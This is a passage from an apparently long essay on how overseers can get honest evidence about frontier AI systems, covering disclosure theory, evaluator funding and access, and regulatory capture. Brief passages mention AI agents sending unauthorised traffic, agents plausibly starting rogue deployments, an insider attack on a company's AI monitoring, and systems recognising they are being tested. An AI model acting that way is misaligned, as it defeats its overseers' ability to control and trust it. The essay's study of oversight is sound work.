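Requiring senders to fill all three places would have changed almost nothing, because senders with fifty signals hardly ever left a place empty. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring more evidence always helps the receiver. Their theory supports this, but their data are less clear. With fifty signals available, receivers learned no more from three than from one. The correlations were 0.15 and 0.23 respectively, a difference that could be chance. Asking a developer for a few more results that it chooses may therefore achieve little unless the overseer gets a large share of the results.

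A minority of senders, 18% in the simplest version of the game, were honest enough to avoid showing favourable signals when they knew the state was low. Some people in AI companies probably behave the same way, though a company's lawyers and managers also influence what it publishes.

### Lists, logs and refusals

Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. A required list of tests deals with much of this problem. If every developer must run twenty named tests and report all the results, developers can't choose which tests to report, and an overseer who sees that a result is missing knows that the developer either withheld it or didn't run the test.

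Developers will also run hundreds of tests that aren't on the list, and for these a log is more useful. If the developer's software records every test when it starts, before anyone knows the result, the overseer can see which tests were run. The overseer can then pick a random sample from the log and ask for those results in full. This way the developer can't choose which results the overseer sees, and the overseer doesn't have to read everything. The log will still miss any test that somebody runs outside the logging system.

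When a developer refuses to hand over evidence, the overseer can draw an adverse inference, the legal term for assuming that the missing evidence was unfavourable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count unexplained refusals against a company, and the theory gives a rough guide to how heavily. If the overseer thinks there is an even chance that the test took place, silence should lower its estimate of the result from 0.5 to 0.41. If it is 99% sure, the estimate should fall to 0.09. Treating every gap as proof of a terrible result would be unfair to a developer that has nothing to show. But if the log lists the test and the overseer has offered a secure way to view the result, few innocent explanations remain.

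A legal duty to disclose helps only if breaking it is expensive. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms under such a duty still weigh the likely penalty against the gain from hiding information. In January 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years. A developer that expects to earn billions from a system might consider a fine of that size worth risking, especially if it doubted anyone would find out.

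### Informants with opposed interests

Like a court, an overseer can hear from more than one side. It could ask a rival company, hire critics whose pay depends on finding faults, or invite evidence from people who say the system harmed them. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the classic argument for this. Someone paid to investigate both sides of a question may find strong evidence for each, in which case the evidence cancels out and the investigator earns no reward. It can therefore be cheaper to motivate two people who each argue one side.

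However, adding an informant does not always make the others disclose more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied informants who each hold different evidence and can hide it but not forge it. If neither hiding nor disclosing costs anything, a second informant does not change what the first one discloses, so the overseer gains only the second informant's own evidence.

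If a developer risks fines or exposure by hiding information, a second informant makes the developer more open. The developer will take that risk only if its silence leaves the overseer with too good an impression. It must expect the second informant's evidence to move that impression towards the truth, on average, so it gains less by staying silent.

If disclosing is the burdensome part, the effect reverses. A developer may then stay silent to avoid that burden, even though the overseer will think somewhat worse of it than it deserves. It can expect the other informant's evidence to correct the impression on average. Kartik and colleagues show that the overseer can be worse off with two informants than with one, even if the two want opposite conclusions.

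An overseer should therefore make it easy for experts to disclose what they know, and against their interest to conceal it, before it spends much on extra informants. It should also check that the informants' interests are opposed. Two rival developers may disagree about whose system is safer while both hope the regulator never asks about a weakness they share.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can help the overseer by revealing a hidden result, but it may be enough to confirm that the test took place. The overseer can then be nearly certain that the developer has a result, so the developer must either publish it or let the overseer assume the worst. The law could protect this kind of report with little risk to trade secrets, since the fact that a company ran a test is usually much less sensitive than what it found.

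The possibility that someone will report a bad result also makes concealing it riskier. If fifty people know about the result, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Legal protection against dismissal or lawsuits presumably raises each person's chance of reporting. But the overall chance could be much lower than 64%, because in practice people's decisions are not independent. Employees who have seen one colleague punished may all keep quiet.

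A company can also respond by telling fewer people. If only three know, the chance of exposure falls to about 6%, but the company's own safety staff are left without information they need. An overseer who finds that oddly few people had access to a serious result has reason to ask why.

Whistleblowers may have a grudge, hope for a reward, or have seen only part of what happened. An overseer can still reasonably use an unsupported accusation to decide which documents to request, and then judge those documents.

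### When the direction of the bias is unclear

All of this assumes that the overseer knows which way the developer is biased. Developers usually want their systems to look safe. But an AI company may also want its system to look alarmingly powerful, to impress investors or recruits, or to encourage rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

This uncertainty lets developers hide many more results. Suppose the overseer knows that a test of dangerous abilities took place, but thinks the developer is equally likely to want a high score or a low one. Silence could then conceal a low score or a high one, so the overseer's best estimate stays at 0.5. Developers that want a high score hide everything below 0.5, and those that want a low score hide everything above it. Half of all results stay hidden, whereas an overseer who knew which kind of score the developer wanted would have seen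 them all.

It can help to have the developer address investors and regulators together. Wolitzky notes that public statements can be more credible than private ones when a speaker would like to mislead two listeners in opposite directions. A company that tells both groups the same thing about its system's hacking skills can't easily exaggerate them to investors and play them down to regulators. But an engineer who would speak frankly to a trusted evaluator may say nothing useful with investors listening.

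### When the developer doesn't know either

The theory also assumes that the developer knows the answer, or at least has the evidence. Even with complete candour, OpenAI could not have explained its agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, because its engineers did not understand what it meant until July.

An expert with a stake in the answer can also avoid learning inconvenient facts. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), an expert who must pay for information passes on everything it learns under fairly general conditions, but it learns less because it has no reason to pay for information it would want to hide. In Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2023), the expert similarly influences the listener by choosing what not to learn, and never by successful deception. A developer could do the same by testing a new training method thoroughly in easy conditions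 and never in hard ones. Its files would then contain no damaging results, so overseers could not uncover any through logs, penalties or whistleblowers.

Addressing this requires either a duty to run the test or an overseer who can run it. Even then, a reassuring result is hard evidence only if the overseer can check whether the system recognised that it was being tested.

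## Incentives of a challenger whom the builder pays, picks or admits

An overseer who can run a test may still have reasons to choose an easy one or to word the result gently. A developer can create those reasons without asking for a favour, by paying the challenger, picking who gets the work, or deciding whether a challenger may come back. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still need its permission to see an unreleased model, so payment, selection and access need separate treatment.

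### How pressure reaches an honest reviewer

Payment influences an evaluation through small decisions, such as whether an odd result deserves another week of work, or whether to write "some evidence" or "strong evidence". Many of these decisions could reasonably go either way, and an evaluator who likes the client or needs next year's contract may settle most of them in the client's favour without noticing.

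A developer that chooses its evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator reports what they believe. Suppose a system's true risk is 50 on a 100-point scale, and evaluators' honest estimates vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10 because some are habitually stricter than others. If the developer knows who is lenient and picks the most lenient of five evaluators, it can expect a score about 12 points too low. With ten to choose from, it can expect a score about 15 points too low.

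The wish to keep access can influence even an evaluator who cares only about the public. Suppose publishing a borderline criticism would do an amount of good g but raise the chance of losing access by p, and the future findings that access makes possible would do an amount of good V. The evaluator will hold back whenever pV is greater than g. If g is 1, V is 30 and p is 5%, the expected loss is 1.5, so withholding the criticism looks like the responsible choice. But future findings do good only if they are published, so if the evaluator withholds those for the same reason, access is worth less than 30.

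### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment and selection comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of the plants hire and pay a private firm to do it.

Under the scheme's rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

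Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report an experiment on all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. The researchers and the regulator left about half the plants under the old system. For the other half, they changed four things over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
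- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that this could happen. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit. The colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have favoured readings just under the limit, which look compliant without looking too good:

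| Dust and soot readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Colleges' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had improved most.

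Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Changing the incentives produced most of the improvement without replacing the auditors, even though psychologists had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial, however hard they try.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got them all together. Duflo and colleagues expect each to be weak alone. A plant could undermine the effect of a higher fee with a side payment if nobody repeated the measurements. Repeating them would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. The old three-year limit suggests that rotation doesn't help much when the client picks the next auditor.

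For AI, the experiment is strong evidence that how a reviewer is paid and appointed can matter more than the reviewer's certificates. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because many of Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

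The unannounced checks would be the hardest part to copy, because nobody can remeasure the chance that an AI system will sabotage its developer the way a second team can resample a chimney. A second team could still rerun some of an evaluator's tests and reread a random sample of its transcripts, which would catch invented or careless results but not a poor choice of test.

### What happened when S&P began charging issuers

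Credit rating agencies are closer to AI evaluators because they make judgements about rare events instead of taking measurements. An agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower, or issuer, is to repay. At first, investors paid for the grades. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated some of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

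Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but rose to the same level after S&P began charging issuers. The rise occurred only among bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

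The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it cut the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year on a typical bond in 1974. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general change in the economy can't explain the result. But the evidence comes from one change at one company, and something else at S&P may have changed in the same year.

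*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for a more favourable explanation, that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better private information. In the study, more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. Compared with investor-paid agencies, issuer-paid agencies also became better at predicting defaults and predicted them sooner. On this view, S&P's ratings rose partly because it had learned more.

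Both explanations may be right, since an agency can become better informed and slightly too generous at the same time. The pattern across bonds doesn't distinguish between them, because a weaker borrower may have both more to gain from a generous grade and more private information to share. Work by Strobl and Xia (2011), which Duflo and colleagues cite, points to some bias. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

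An AI developer could likewise give an evaluator it pays more information than it would give a stranger, so banning payment could leave evaluators less informed. But a tilt of a fifth of a category is easy to miss. In AI it might be the difference between "we can't rule this out" and "we consider this unlikely". Investors can eventually check bond ratings against defaults, but there are almost no outcomes against which to check assessments of catastrophic AI risk. Researchers detected the tilt at S&P because a second agency, with a different payer for part of the period, had graded the same bonds. This is a good reason to have evaluators with different sources of income assess the same model.

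Charging the people who rely on a report doesn't guarantee neutrality either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings favoured the interests of the investor who was paying. This bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. For example, banks that use AI models could pay for evaluations, but a bank that had already built its business on one model would not be neutral.

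### Who pays for evaluations of frontier AI

Developers run most of the evaluations they publish themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators that help assess them.

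The rest of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. The map depends on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose, so it may miss some ties. It also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as months of expert work. Developers should test their own systems, so a high internal share isn't a fault in itself. It is more worrying that so few outsiders check those tests.

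Evaluators fund themselves in quite different ways. METR relies mainly on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It lists the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AISI among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

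METR has tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier fundraising post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from AI company employees if they weren't senior decision makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

AI companies still give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes named free model access as one of METR's conflicting incentives, which seems right. An evaluator can't buy access to an unreleased model, so it has to accept some of this help. But METR could pay the ordinary price for the models it uses in everyday work, and it now seems able to afford that.

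Apollo Research takes the opposite view and generally asks developers for "a fair market value for the work", according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

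A company that pays a normal price hasn't done the evaluator a favour, and fees can support more evaluators than donations can. But banning fees that depend on the outcome doesn't remove the evaluator's hope of another contract. S&P's grades rose even though, as far as the evidence shows, issuers didn't pay extra for good ones.

Apollo's position became more complicated in January 2026, when it changed from a non-profit project to a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include a social mission. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it had raised money from investors to build products that monitor and control AI coding agents. It is prioritizing customers "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which could include the companies whose models it evaluates. It has a separate product team and reserves some board seats for directors independent of the company and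 its funders.

Those safeguards may help, but a harsh evaluation could now lose Apollo a sale as well as a contract. In financial auditing, US law restricts which other services an auditor may offer a client, after scandals in which consulting fees gave auditors a reason to be lenient. Apollo could avoid the problem by not selling its monitoring products to any developer it evaluates, though it would lose some of its most likely customers.

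Other evaluators are moving towards common rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluations, which cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when people should step aside because of a conflict of interest. Such rules deal with the most obvious conflicts but can do little about a donor with ties to a developer.

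### Donors with ties to developers

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* calls Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) the biggest funder of AI safety work "by far", and says its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a $2,178,700 grant to Apollo.

Open Philanthropy notes that the British and American government institutes also used several tests developed with its grants when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The funder deserves credit for supporting those tests, but if one foundation overlooks a kind of risk, both non-profit and government evaluators may lack a test for it.

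Several donors are close to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter, traces some of the links. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended some of the donations METR received.

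The newsletter's funding totals are inconsistent and best ignored. It found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant, and it gives one example that suggests independence. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices and is funded mainly by Tallinn, has consistently ranked Anthropic first but has also lowered Anthropic's score three times. This is only mild evidence, because an observer can't tell what SaferAI would have done with a different donor.

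Donors can influence evaluators without interfering with any result, because they decide which organisations exist and which questions get money. An evaluator may therefore avoid a project that its main funder would find uninteresting or embarrassing. Having many unrelated donors reduces this problem. METR has enough donors that it could probably survive losing any one of them, though it hasn't published how much each gives.

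### Experts who own shares

AI companies often pay staff, including those who judge whether a model is safe, partly in shares. Staff gain or lose money with the company's value for as long as they hold the shares, whereas a fee ends with the contract. Suppose a reviewer holds $5 million in shares, and reporting a serious finding would delay a launch and reduce the company's value by 2%. Reporting it would cost the reviewer $100,000, even if no manager objected.

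The 2011 bank guidance said validators should have no stake in whether a model passes, and a staff reviewer who owns shares in the company clearly has one. As some people argue, shares also give staff a reason to prevent disasters that would ruin the company, but that incentive is limited because a shareholder can't lose more than the shares are worth, however much harm the system does to other people.

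A company could pay its safety reviewers cash instead of shares of the same value. Refusing them shares without replacing the money would make safety jobs less attractive than jobs building more capable models, and some good people would switch. Reviewers could also sell the shares they already hold, but employees of private companies often can't do this freely.

The same problem arises when people leave a developer to join an evaluator. Apollo's recusal rule is sensible, but the person with the most shares in a company may also be the one who understands its systems best. The evaluator could let that person explain the company's methods to colleagues but not help reach the conclusions. Bank supervisors treated developers the same way, letting validators use their explanations as long as the developers did not make the judgement.

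An evaluator can hold shares as an organisation too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and publishes tests of AI models, says in *Support us* that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Spreading the money over many companies gives it little reason to favour any one of them, but still gives it a small stake in the whole industry doing well. That stake would matter more if Epoch AI advised a government on whether to slow the industry down.

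### What METR gave up for access

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the best available study of dependence on access, because METR described how that dependence affected its work. No company paid for the assessment, and no law compelled the four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to take part. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had described the general situation that January in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026): "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts".

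METR assessed the companies as they stood between 16 February and 16 March. It went through these steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its internal models and non-public information, including trends in its pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. This was a notice and not a request for approval, though METR made minor edits after they commented.

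METR assessed whole companies, so it did not have to wait for a product launch. It organised its evidence around whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without permission. It also drew on an exercise in which someone had attacked Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. An Anthropic employee had proposed that exercise separately.

Until they approved the use of their information, the companies could leave without METR telling anyone. They could also have METR remove or anonymise non-public details about them. METR mentioned such removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It said it had removed some interesting supporting details without any specific note.

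METR said that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

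METR says that the need for good relations influenced which claims it included. Each omission is easy to defend, because most careful writers would drop a weak and marginal claim, whoever it was about. But although readers can tell from the disclosure which way to adjust for this pressure, they can't tell how far, because they can't see how many claims METR narrowly excluded.

The four companies named in the public report all stayed, but the silent exit option means a fifth could have joined, received a worrying private report and left, and the public report would look the same. Any other developer may be absent because it left, because it refused, or because METR never asked it. A company with something to hide therefore loses little by withdrawing.

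Leaving out comparisons also removes one of the main advantages of an evaluator that sees several companies. Readers learned much more about Mythos 5 from AISI's comparison of eight models than they would have from a report on that model alone. A ranking can also shame the lowest-ranked company into improving, which is probably why companies dislike rankings.

METR tells its staff not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information and to avoid sweeping statements about them. Staff use codenames for unreleased models, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to people who know which company is involved. These rules protect secrets that METR has promised to keep, and without them it would quickly lose access. But because of the rules, some of the best-informed outsiders can say less in public than a journalist could.

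METR still judged the pilot a clear improvement on its earlier arrangements. That seems fair, since METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, a finding that a captive evaluator would be unlikely to publish. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Two simple changes would make the next report more informative. METR could publish the list of participants at the start, so that a company could still leave but everyone would know. It could also describe the kinds of material it removed, as it did after its evaluation of GPT-5, when Sato, a METR researcher, listed the redactions in reply to a reader. They included details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report. A list like that is easier to assess than a general assurance that nothing important is missing.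 Some companies might refuse these terms, which would be a loss, but a refusal at the start would at least be public.

### Random assignment

If an outside body assigned evaluators to developers at random, a reputation for leniency would not win an evaluator more work. If one of three qualified evaluators were lenient, a developer free to choose would hire it every time, but a random draw would pick it one time in three. Brundage and colleagues propose the milder remedy of standardising the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

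The main objection to assigning evaluators at random is that frontier AI has too few of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more volunteered than the researchers needed. Qualified AI evaluators are much scarcer, and they aren't interchangeable. Random assignment could send a specialist in AI deception to assess biological weapons risks, or replace a team that had spent a year learning how one company trains its models.

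A better version for now would have a public body choose from a list of qualified evaluators, after excluding those with conflicts of interest, and draw lots only when several could do the job equally well. The body would need enough knowledge to judge who is qualified. Developers might also pressure the body, but they would at least have to persuade someone other than the evaluator they hope to influence.

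### A pooled levy

Developers could pay into a common fund that would pay the evaluators. If a developer owed the same amount whatever an evaluator found, it couldn't punish a critical report by cutting the fee. The sums would be small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so a fund covering five companies might need several million dollars a year.

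If the developers run the fund, it replaces five separate clients with one larger client. If contributions are voluntary, the biggest contributor can threaten to leave. A compulsory levy with independent managers would avoid both problems, but it requires a law.

The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors fixed fees from someone other than the client, but it provides little evidence about how to make an industry fund those fees through a levy. The researchers raised the money for their central fund themselves, so the plants got their audits free. A levy that charged them 45,000 rupees, almost twice what they had been paying, might have met more resistance.

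### Insurers

An insurer that covers harm from an AI system loses money if the system is dangerous, so it has reason to hire a demanding evaluator. It can also get access more easily than METR can, because it can refuse to sell a policy to a company that won't let evaluators in. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buy only from frontier developers that carry explicit cover for AI risks, in which case a developer that was refused a policy could lose government sales.

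But an insurer cares only about the losses it has agreed to pay. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 billion, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million for society and $1 million for the insurer. The insurer would not willingly spend more than $1 million to remove the risk, even though removing it would be worth $100 million to society.

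Insurers also compete for customers, so one with easier inspections might win business. They may decide not to cover the risk at all, since some have asked regulators about excluding AI-related harm from their policies. Insurance is a poor way to pay for tests of catastrophic risks, but it could work well for frequent, moderate harms such as leaked data or faulty software, because insurers would soon learn from claims which evaluators do good work.

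### Public money

A government can pay evaluators from taxes and choose them itself. AISI says that evaluations by governments and other third parties are often seen as legitimate because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to examine. That choice is valuable because a developer or commercial customer might never pay to look for a danger that would embarrass it.

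But governments have their own interests. A minister who wants an AI company to build its next office in the country may not welcome a damaging report from a public institute, and the institute's budget can shrink after an election. Public funding doesn't guarantee access to models either. AISI also describes evaluators as a "constructive partner" to developers, and an institute that has to negotiate for its next unreleased model has much the same reason as METR to be tactful.

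Public bodies do not always pay for the tests they use, either. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, gave Apart Research $200,000 for a team to develop measures of manipulation by AI systems for the European AI Office before the office's enforcement powers took effect in August. The regulator may be independent of the developers and still depend on a donor for a test it needs.

Of these ways of paying, only insurance might guarantee continued access, and only when a developer can't do without it. An evaluator could reduce the problem by negotiating an access agreement for a fixed period, such as two years, that requires the developer to publish its reasons if it ends the agreement early. The developer could still retaliate when the agreement is due for renewal, but the evaluator would have time to publish several reports first. Criticism in one report would be less likely to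 deprive it of the information it needs for the next.

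## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from ignorance

If payment, selection and access all give an overseer reasons to favour the developer for long enough, it may come to do so routinely, which people usually call capture. But an overseer that doesn't understand the system may make the same decisions, and so may one that has examined it carefully and agrees with the developer. The cause matters because hiring more experts would help an ignorant overseer but might not help a captured one.

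### What an accuser has to prove

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process that repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry, through the industry's own intent and action. On this definition, anyone who alleges capture has to show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated specifically enough that critics could prove the statement wrong.
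2. That policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. That the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Most accusations of capture don't meet this standard. People often cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of federal railroad regulation. Olney expected the regulator to adopt the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

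Evidence that an industry gained from a rule is also not enough to show capture, since almost every rule benefits somebody. In 1927 the US radio regulator refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which protected existing stations from competition. Later scholars treated this as a classic case of capture. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study found essentially no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

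Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because companies rarely write down an intention to harm the public. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the safety policies that regulated companies propose. That pattern seems to justify an investigation but not a finding of capture, since the agency might have agreed with the proposals because they were good.

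Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose oversight brings benefits worth 100 and costs 30 to run, and industry influence destroys 40 of the benefits. The public still gains 30, so abolishing the oversight would make things worse. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If influence destroyed 80, the public would lose 10, and the oversight would need to be replaced or scrapped. They call this strong capture, and suspect that it is rare and that weak capture is common.

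Older work on regulatory capture dealt mostly with companies that used regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem now is "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. AI developers could have reason to attempt either, but an evaluation that misses dangers is closer to the corrosive kind.

### Interest, outlook and information

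The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture through material interest in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry can offer politicians votes and money, and it has far more reason to organise than the public does. If a rule costs each of 100 million people one dollar and gives five companies $20 million each, the companies will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone else will write to object. For agency staff, the reward may be a well-paid job in the industry later.

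Regulators can also come to favour an industry without expecting anything in return. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. Laboratory experiments support parts of this. In one, players in a bargaining game offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect assigned the labels at random.

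Kwak gives an example from 2010 of a regulator who shared the industry's outlook. Staff of the new US consumer finance agency were visiting a large bank, and an executive mistook someone in the room for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's regular regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Regulators of large banks often keep staff on site, much as METR now has six people in Anthropic's offices. Those six will spend their days among capable colleagues who mostly believe that Anthropic is a responsible company.

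Cultural capture is very hard to prove. In the 1990s, while Citibank was fighting a lawsuit over credit card late fees, the OCC proposed a rule that classed such fees as interest. The rule helped Citibank win in the Supreme Court. But Kwak concedes that the rule might have made credit cheaper by freeing banks from fifty states' fee rules, so an official could have supported it for good reasons, bad ones or both.

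The third route is technical information. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who described "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). US agencies must consider everything people submit about a proposed rule. A company can send thousands of pages of complicated material, and an agency that overlooks a point risks losing in court. Consumer groups that can't afford experts to read the material drop out, leaving officials to discuss the rule mainly with the industry.

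Complex arguments can capture a regulator even when they are short. In Hakenes and Schnabel's *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, a model of bank supervision, sophisticated banks can find arguments against tighter rules that the regulator doesn't understand, and the regulator accepts these arguments to avoid looking incompetent. An AI overseer should therefore make it easy for staff to say that they didn't follow a safety argument, and should treat that as a reason to withhold approval.

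### McCarty's model of a complex industry

The political scientist Nolan McCarty's model, in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), produces decisions that favour industry with no bribes and no change of outlook. It assumes the following:

- A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a company.
- The company knows far more than anyone else about what different policies would do.
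- The agency finds it very hard to build expertise of its own, and can learn only by monitoring how the company regulates itself.

McCarty's main result is that the more complex the policy area, the further outcomes shift towards what the company prefers. A simplified example, which isn't McCarty's own mathematics, gives the intuition. Suppose an honest regulator wants safety rules of strictness 10 and the company wants 4. If the regulator writes the rules alone, the real strictness will be 10 on average but will miss by a typical error of σ, because the regulator doesn't fully understand the system. The company can instead offer a scheme with a known strictness x. If the regulator's loss is the square of the distance from 10, it should accept whenever (10 − x)² ≤ σ². The company will offer the laxest scheme that the regulator would accept:

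| Regulator's typical error, σ | Strictness the company offers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 or more | 4, exactly what the company wants |

At the bottom of the table, accepting the company's proposal is the best the regulator can do, even though it makes the regulator look bought. A regulator with better experts would get stricter rules from the same company. In a complex field, it is therefore risky to infer capture from decisions that favour the company.

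In McCarty's model, a company also invests less in regulating itself when the agency's goals differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. A developer that expects every new safety test to become an expensive requirement may invent fewer tests. An overseer could reduce this fear by promising not to penalise a company for finding a problem, while still requiring the company to fix it.

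AISI runs its own tests and has found things that developers had not reported, so the assumption that an agency can learn only from the company is too strong for much of AI oversight. The assumption fits training histories and internal incidents better, because outsiders can't observe them directly. Leniency on those subjects is therefore weaker evidence of capture than leniency on something the overseer has tested itself.

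The remedies for collusion and ignorance can conflict. Some economists recommend dividing oversight among several regulators, so that a company would have to win over all of them. Moss and Carpenter warn that in McCarty's setting this might make matters worse, because each regulator would have fewer experts and depend more on the industry. So few people can evaluate frontier AI that several small institutes, each relying on the developer's explanation, could be worse than one capable institute.

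### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows how hard it can be to tell regulatory capture from ignorance, even after long investigations. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

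US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The employees who acted for the FAA worked under Boeing managers. The delegated work included approving much of the evidence that the aircraft's systems, MCAS among them, met safety requirements.

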